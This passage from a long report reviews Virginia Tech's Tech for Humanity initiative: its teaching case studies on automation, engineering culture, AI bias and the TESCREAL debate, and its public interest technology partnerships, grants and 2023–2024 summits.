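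Kretser's abstract clearly shows three of the five parts: background on real developments, such as the brain-implant company Neuralink and AI voice assistants; a hypothetical story; and questions for discussion. The parents' doubts supply some of the conflict that the center wanted from the objections, and identity and cultural diversity would suit a commentary. But the abstract doesn't mention a separate framework of objections or commentary.

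Another of Kretser's cases, *A Case Study on the Future of Humanity* (2025), suggests that authors treated the format loosely. It considers what would happen if robots replaced human workers. It has a background section with definitions, a four-part narrative, nine discussion questions and a group activity. It has no framework for objections and no reflective commentary, only a short conclusion that lists what students should have learned.

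The omission is a serious flaw here because the narrative is the transcript of an excited YouTube video about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. The narrator calls the replacement of human labor "inevitable" and repeats Elon Musk's forecasts of 100 million robots a year at a production cost below $20,000 each. Kretser asks good questions about who would gain and whether earlier industrial revolutions had similar effects, but never directly asks students whether they should believe the forecasts. In the video, Musk acknowledges that people have compared him to the boy who cried wolf, so a class could check his earlier predictions against what happened.

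The closing activity is better because it makes students design something instead of only reporting how they feel. Kretser points out that if robots did nearly all the work, a government could no longer tax wages and might depend on the robot companies it was supposed to regulate. Students must devise a system in which the government could still act fairly. The problem is a little easier than Kretser suggests, since governments can also tax land and sales.

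### Engineers, ideology and existential risk

Giles's *Engineering Gaze Case Study* follows the planned format more closely. It describes the "engineering gaze", a way of seeing that engineers learn in training, and adapts the term from the "male gaze" of feminist film theory. Engineers learn to model the users of a system as part of the problem but to leave themselves out, as if they were neutral observers. They then judge a design by its speed, cost or scale, and regard its effects on society as someone else's concern.

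In the narrative, Giles traces the history of AI from the 1956 Dartmouth College conference that helped found the field, and finds that mathematicians outnumbered people from psychology, electrical engineering or physics by roughly two to one among the founders. Giles argues that a standard AI textbook still reflects much the same disciplines, and that this narrow training has contributed to a "crisis of failure" in AI. Nine questions follow, then four reflective discussions with their own questions. The framework for objections is missing again, although Giles asks about the disadvantages of having outsiders work on AI.

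A class could raise several objections. The textbook names philosophy as one of AI's foundations, and Giles plays this down by matching the textbook's philosophers with the logicians among AI's founders. Giles also writes that engineers "effectively cannot see or hear" the concerns of outsiders. Yet the critics cited in the case include Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, and Cathy O'Neil, who has a doctorate in mathematics. Humanists don't all agree with Giles either. Giles cites the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who was running a humanities and technology program at Virginia Tech in the 1970s, for the view that technology is value-neutral.

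Giles's best example is a risk-scoring system for criminal courts. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it wrongly labeled Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white defendants. Giles concludes that a programmer with no understanding of society is very unlikely to reduce fairness to an equation. The later debate over this system partly supports that conclusion. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and researchers then proved that an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both senses when the groups reoffend at different rates. It took mathematics to show that somebody has to choose between the two kinds of fairness, but mathematics can't determine which one to choose.

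Giles's *Silicon Valley Ideologies* (2025) is more polemical. Giles argues that technology companies promote a cluster of beliefs abbreviated as TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several involve hopes of moving beyond present human limits or settling space. In Giles's view, these beliefs mainly benefit a technical elite, and talk of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) often takes priority over present harms such as bias and inequality. Johnson shares the concern about inequality, but the argument about existential risk is Giles's.

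One reply is that the acronym joins things that don't belong together. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an Asterisk magazine article critical of the label, describes effective altruism as a community that uses reason and evidence to improve the world, and extropianism as a belief in settling space and creating posthuman minds. Someone who gives money to prevent malaria could easily accept the first and find the second absurd.

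The claim that attention to existential risk crowds out concern for present harms can be partly tested. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence against crowding out in public opinion, but it leaves open whether the same is true of research funding or lawmakers' time, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry.

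Giles's *Silicon Valley Ideologies* would be a better teaching case if it included these replies. Calling a risk speculative does not settle how much attention it deserves, since people sensibly insure houses they don't expect to burn down. *AI Risk Management* (Giles, 2025) is more practical. It contrasts the hype about AI with the harm some systems have done and introduces a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

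The case closest to Johnson's idea of a new technologist may be Aaron Brantly's "The Machine in the Loop," about people with type 1 diabetes. Commercial insulin systems were expensive and their workings were secret, so patients and caregivers wrote their own software to monitor glucose and calculate doses. They gained control and saved money. But the developers are volunteers who disclaim liability and work outside Food and Drug Administration rules, so it is unclear who would answer for a dangerous dose. These patients brought knowledge that the manufacturers lacked, and they had a say in the design because they could write code. Their experience gives some support to Johnson's wish to broaden the profession, and is a reason to keep technical skill in the definition of a technologist.

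### Evidence of learning

Virginia Tech recommends the minor to students with a statement from Jimmy Ivory, a professor of media studies, and says employers increasingly want graduates who understand the human context of technology. The minor's page gives no enrollment figures or test results showing what students learned.

Giles's case on engineers gives a reason to want such results. American accreditation standards have included ethics for engineering students since 2000, but according to the research Giles cites, assessments of this teaching have been poor. Some instructors lacked expertise, and some universities did only enough to satisfy the accreditors. A six-course minor could do better than a single compulsory class, especially since its students choose to take it. That choice also makes the minor harder to evaluate, because students who sign up probably care about these questions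 already. The university would have to test them at the start and end, and compare them with similar students who didn't take the minor.

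## Technology in the public interest: grants, summits and partners

Johnson's plans for governing technology included teaching students, but he also wanted companies, government agencies and human rights groups to work with the university. He looked for allies in public interest technology, a young field. The Henry Luce Foundation, which a co-founder of *Time* magazine established in 1936, paid for a research project and two summits.

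### Public interest technology

Public interest technology is a field of teaching, research and practice that aims to make technology serve the public good and be accountable to the public. *Public Interest Technology*, a page from Florida International University's Gordon Institute, describes it as the use of technological expertise to address society's problems. That would include an engineer who repairs a state's system for unemployment claims, but perhaps not a historian who asks why the state built it that way. Siegel Family Endowment's *Public Interest Technology at SFE* gives a broader description that includes both, because this funder also supports people who "critically examine technology's impact on civic life." Johnson needed the broader description because he wanted humanists to count as technologists.

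Public interest technology starts from what the public needs, whether or not a company would gain by providing it. Under corporate responsibility, a company decides how much good to do and can stop when it becomes expensive. People can still do public interest work inside a company. The Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN), the field's main academic body, wants graduates to use technology for the public good in both the public and private sectors. A bank employee who looks for discrimination in the bank's lending software might qualify, though much would depend on whether the bank let outsiders see the results.

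A volunteer who builds an app for a charity such as a food bank may do a lot of good, but has usually assumed that the charity needs an app. In its 2026 call for student design competitions, PIT-UN told organizers not to make that assumption and warned against "treating a political or relational problem as a data or efficiency problem." Students who talked to families might learn that the food bank closes before most of the parents finish work, in which case longer opening hours would help more than software. Rebecca Hester used the same reasoning when she objected to microchips for asylum seekers.

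In December 2022, Virginia Tech promoted Johnson from assistant vice provost for the humanities to associate vice provost for public interest technology. His new job was to build agreement among the colleges on research, teaching and public engagement in the field, and to strengthen the university's ties with policy, human rights and civil liberties organizations. Ron Fricker, the vice provost for faculty affairs, said that Johnson would position the university "to lead at the human frontier of technology."

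Most of this resembled what Johnson was already doing as head of Tech for Humanity, but his new title was in the provost's office and included the field's name. His success is hard to judge because Virginia Tech announced no targets and "consensus across disciplines" is difficult to measure. The only specific task in the announcement was a national summit the following June, which took place.

### The university network

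New America, a think tank in Washington, convened PIT-UN in 2019 with the Ford and Hewlett foundations. According to Siegel Family Endowment (2023), Andreen Soley of New America had met with university presidents and provosts who wanted a shared language for public interest technology and a way to compare successful projects. New America's *The Public Interest Technology University Network* reports that the network grew from 21 members in 2019 to 63 in 2023. The network also gives grants, which totaled just under $1 million for ten projects in 2024. Its first month of career events, in October 2023, drew nearly 1,400 students and more than 150 employers.

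Johnson was a faculty fellow of the network, and the programs of both Tech for Humanity summits include Soley's biography. Judging by these documented ties, New America was the initiative's closest outside partner.

The network's funders have included the Mastercard Impact Fund, Schmidt Futures and the Raikes Foundation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Jeff Raikes was a senior executive at Microsoft, so some of the money for making technology accountable came from fortunes made in technology. The field therefore has the same problem as the corporate ethics grants that Virginia Tech welcomed in 2019, though this doesn't show that donors influenced the work. A network with several funders can probably resist pressure better than a laboratory with one.

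PIT-UN was still operating in 2026, when it invited universities to join or renew for the 2026–27 academic year and scheduled online member meetings for April and November. Membership carries modest obligations. A university's president, provost or other leader must sign a statement of commitment, and the university must send people to the network's meetings and working groups. The membership forms do not list current members, so they do not show whether Virginia Tech is one.

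It is also unclear how closely New America is still involved. A separate nonprofit, New Venture Fund, handles the network's money, but this may not be a sign of a split. Hewlett Foundation's *New Venture Fund* (2023) shows that the arrangement already existed in September 2023, when Hewlett awarded the network $1 million for three years.

### Future Humans, Human Futures

The largest known grant for Johnson's work with outside scholars was $500,000 from the Luce Foundation's program in religion and theology. The foundation awarded it to Virginia Tech on June 11, 2020, for a three-year project called "Future Humans, Human Futures," with Johnson as principal investigator. His views on machines and human identity shaped the project, but its purpose was to help other scholars of religion do new research.

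The main part of the plan was a series of week-long summer institutes. Luce would pay for scholars of religion and theology to meet experts in artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and cybernetics, which here means combining humans with machines. A theologian might learn from an engineer what a brain implant can do, then write about whether having one changes what a person is. The plan also included workshops, annual lectures and public summits.

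Virginia Tech's *Future Humans-Human Futures* lists three themes for the research:

- What makes someone human, especially as armies combine soldiers with machines.
- Whether humans are exceptional, and how different religions have approached that question.
- How liberation theology, which reads religion from the standpoint of the oppressed, might respond to AI, cybernetics and genetic engineering.

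The project was to cover Christianity, Islam, Judaism, Buddhism, Hinduism, Native American religions, and Orisa devotional traditions such as Yoruba and Candomblé. Johnson's center argued that scholars of religion were "uniquely positioned" to study these issues because religions have worked hardest on the ultimate meaning of being human. Philosophers and anthropologists could fairly dispute "uniquely." The center's better reason was that scholars of religion know the history of the theory of fetishism, so they may notice when someone makes a similar argument about people with implants or edited genes.

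A more surprising partner was Do Good X, an accelerator (a training program for new businesses) for entrepreneurs who want to do social good. It was to help lead the institutes' workshops and produce the public summits. The Virginia Tech announcement doesn't explain what a business accelerator would teach theologians. Perhaps it was meant to help them turn ideas into projects that people outside universities would use. Do Good X isn't listed in the published program of either Tech for Humanity summit.

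There is no public record of which institutes met, who attended or what they published. A Georgetown University biography of Johnson, written before one of his books came out in 2022, describes him as leading "a series of research institutes and symposia" but names no participants. The project began during a pandemic that made week-long meetings difficult, so Johnson may have postponed the institutes, held them online or replaced them. They may also have gone ahead as planned with little publicity. Scholars often publish years after a workshop and mention the funder only in a footnote, so the lack of publications is weaker evidence that the institutes did not meet than the lack of recorded dates.

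According to Virginia Tech's *Luce Grant Announcement*, $20,000 of the grant was for English conversations with immigrant farm laborers, to reduce the effects of the pandemic on essential workers. This part of the grant had the clearest result. The center ran the classes online in fall 2020 with the Legal Aid Justice Center and the Coalition for Justice. Twenty students and local residents taught them, according to the Virginia Tech Center for Humanities' *Spring 2021 Newsletter* (2021).

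Legal Aid organizers had spent six summers getting to know workers from Mexico on Virginia's Eastern Shore. The workers had temporary farm visas, lived in isolated labor camps, and often shared no language with their supervisors. English lessons were among their most common requests. The center called the program a great success but did not report how many workers took part or how much English they learned. Unlike many technology projects, though, the program provided something the workers had asked for. The grant was also meant to encourage research on surveillance and religious communities during the pandemic, but no results from that research have turned up.

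### The summit of June 2023

The first Tech for Humanity Summit took place on June 29, 2023, at Virginia Tech's research center in Arlington, near Washington. More than 60 people from technology, government, nonprofits and universities attended, according to Virginia Tech, and the public could watch online. The Center for Humanities led the event, New America co-hosted it, and Luce sponsored it. The three-year project was just ending, so this was probably one of the public summits planned under the 2020 grant.

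Shannon Raj Singh, a lawyer and former human rights counsel at Twitter, gave the keynote. Singh began with the 2005 car bombing in Beirut that killed former Lebanese prime minister Rafic Hariri and others. Prosecutors built their case on cellphone metadata, which is information about calls, such as the time, the numbers and the nearest cell tower, but not what was said. Phones that moved together and mostly called one another could indicate that their users were working as a team.

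"Our phones are not us," Singh said. This is a legal problem as well as a philosophical one. Metadata can place a phone near a crime, but prosecutors still have to prove who was carrying it, perhaps by showing that it always traveled with another phone that the suspect used to call relatives. The same method that strengthens evidence against bombers would also let a repressive government identify people who attended a protest.

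The first panel was about human rights and "techno-nationalism," the tendency of governments to treat technology as a source of national power. The moderator was Rishi Jaitly, a fellow at the Center for Humanities who had worked at Google and Twitter. The panelists included Amali Tower, the founder of Climate Refugees, and Michael Zelenko, executive editor of Rest of World, which reports on technology outside the West.

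Another panelist, Christopher Harris, led a project at MITRE, a nonprofit that does engineering for the US government, to collect evidence of war crimes. Ukrainians were posting evidence of the Russian invasion on social media, Harris said, but the platforms "are not in the war crimes space." Someone has to decide what to preserve, when to cooperate with authorities and who may see the material. A platform that deletes a gruesome video to protect its users might destroy the best record of a killing, but keeping everything may endanger witnesses. These decisions need engineers, lawyers and people who know the history of the conflict.

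Johnson moderated the second panel, on equity and dignity for workers in an age of automation. The panelists included Lili Gangas of the Kapor Foundation, which works to make the technology industry more inclusive, and Robert Smith of Boeing. Smith was leading the development of a Boeing-sponsored problem-solving curriculum that Virginia Tech was using in some of its classes. New America's *Tech for Humanity Summit* (2023) also lists Laura Maristany, a consultant on technology and government, as a panelist. Virginia Tech's program lists Jennifer Pahlka instead, although it includes Maristany's biography.

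Pahlka was also there as the first winner of the Tech for Humanity Prize, which the organizers meant to award every year for leadership in public interest technology. Pahlka founded Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments use technology to serve people better, and was a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House. Pahlka's book *Recoding America* argues that public services often fail because officials treat carrying out a policy as less important than writing it. The choice suited the field well because much of Pahlka's technical work consists of changing rules and institutions.

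The university's report on the summit was enthusiastic. Jaitly said that the technology world "has not had a stage" for its role in human flourishing. This was unfair to New America, the summit's co-host, which had been bringing universities together on the subject since 2019. Megan Leverage, a consultant who also taught comparative religion, found the conversations new and helpful. She is the only person quoted who had no known part in running the summit or speaking at it, since Jaitly helped lead it and Harris spoke.

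### The summit of June 2024

The second summit was scheduled for June 6, 2024, a few weeks before Johnson stepped down, at Virginia Tech's Arlington campus. The organizers planned a smaller event, with about 50 invited guests and another public livestream. Its subject was also narrower, framed by the question "What is the role of data in securing human rights and dignity?" Luce and New America were involved again.

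The morning panel had people who knew how data can serve rights and how it can threaten them. A city that records the race of every driver its police stop may discover discrimination, while a database of everyone's movements could help the same police force follow its critics. Meme Styles runs Measure, a nonprofit that gives free data help to organizations led by Black, Brown and Indigenous people. The anthropologist Sareeta Amrute was studying how activists in the Indian diaspora use cryptography, which protects people by keeping data from others. They were to appear with Rashida Richardson, a law professor and senior counsel for AI at Mastercard, and Cordelia Yu, a federal official who worked on designing government services.

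The keynote speaker was to be Pamela Dube, vice-chancellor of the Central University of Technology in South Africa and the first woman to lead it. Alfred Ngowi, a deputy vice-chancellor there, was on the afternoon panel. Sending two of its most senior leaders suggests that the university took the connection seriously, but their invitations are the only documented link between the universities. Neither published program describes an agreement, a joint project or a student exchange.

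The programs differ on who else was on that afternoon panel, about human values in a "data-fied" world. New America's *Tech for Humanity Summit 2024* (2024) lists Ngowi, George Chochos of the Vera Institute and Maria Abegunde of Indiana University. Virginia Tech's *Tech for Humanity Summit* (2024) adds Karissa Thacker, a business psychologist associated with Union Theological Seminary, where Johnson took his doctorate. New America's program is probably later, because it names moderators missing from Virginia Tech's, so Thacker may have withdrawn. No report of the day has been found that settles this or confirms that the others spoke. Abegunde is both a scholar and a priest in the Yoruba Orisa tradition, and her inclusion brought the summit close to the original aims of the Luce project.

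The 2024 prize was for Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies racial and gender bias in AI and was to give remarks by video. In 2019, Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. An earlier audit had published the errors of three companies, and all three had since reduced their mistakes on darker-skinned women. Amazon, which the earlier audit had not tested, misclassified about 31% of them. The three companies might have improved anyway, but the comparison is a good reason to think that publishing the errors helped.

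The 2024 summit is the latest known. It is unclear whether Virginia Tech or New America held another or gave the prize again after Johnson left.

### Smaller events and allied programs

Several other activities at Virginia Tech shared the initiative's subject or its people, though some were only loosely part of it. The Tech4Humanity Lab had the most direct connection. In 2021, the Center for Humanities housed the new lab and described it as part of the initiative. The lab studied human security, meaning the safety of people rather than states, and its first projects dealt with surveillance, censorship and data manipulation. It offered researchers powerful computers, mobile devices and simulation software for testing technologies.

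The center also hosted the 2021 Virginia Humanities Conference, which it planned as an online event over four days in March and April. The theme was "Democracy, Technology, and Social Justice," and the call for papers repeated Johnson's argument that humanists must help lead technology. The conference gave the initiative's ideas a wider audience, but it was an annual state event rather than one of the initiative's programs, and speakers could propose papers on any topic in the humanities.

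On April 4, 2023, Johnson, Jaitly, Carlos Evia and Shalini Misra spoke at a Virginia Tech event at a brewery in Alexandria. It was part of Tech on Tap, a series for people in Northern Virginia that began in 2019 (Virginia Tech, 2023). Johnson represented the initiative, and Misra was writing material for its minor. The event was probably the initiative's closest in-person contact with the general public, since both summits were mostly limited to invited guests.

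Jaitly also led the new Institute for Leadership in Technology, which teaches the humanities to people with careers in the technology industry. It complements the minor by reaching people who already make product decisions. The institute was connected to Tech for Humanity through Jaitly and the Center for Humanities, but the 2023 summit program does not describe it as part of the initiative.

### Results of the meetings

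Johnson attracted distinguished guests to the summits, including people from Boeing and MITRE and former White House staff. The organizers hoped the summits would inspire guests to "stake a claim in shaping the future of technology," but the guest list doesn't show whether any of them did something differently afterward. Evidence of that could include a report, a changed policy or a project that guests started together.

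No such report, policy or project has turned up for either summit. New America promised recordings and a set of resources to everyone who registered in 2023, which would preserve the discussion but not show its effect. Harris's questions about war crimes evidence would have been a good subject for written recommendations. The Berkeley Protocol, a guide to using online material in human rights investigations, was a precedent, first released in 2020 by the University of California, Berkeley, and the United Nations human rights office. Like the protocol, written recommendations would have given investigators something to follow or criticize, even if they had not attended the discussion in Arlington.

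Some useful effects of a meeting leave no public trace, such as a lawyer calling an engineer a year later because they once sat at the same table. With about 50 or 60 guests, the organizers could easily have asked everyone after a year whether anything had come of the meeting, but there is no sign that they did.

The best evidence of a lasting relationship is that the Henry Luce Foundation later supported a meeting at the Library of Congress's Kluge Center, led by Johnson, by then at Northwestern, and Timothy Beal of Case Western Reserve University. They planned to draw on lessons from a group of Luce projects on religion, technology and racial justice, and to discuss how philanthropy could give communities more say over technology. The foundation announced the meeting for "this fall" without giving a year, and no account of it has turned up. The foundation's further funding suggests that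 it was reasonably satisfied with the earlier projects.

That relationship moved with Johnson. Virginia Tech's Department of Religion and Culture, where he was a professor, no longer exists. One of the faculty groups that Virginia Tech is supporting in 2026–27 aims to bring together the university's remaining scholars of religion and work out the future of their field there.
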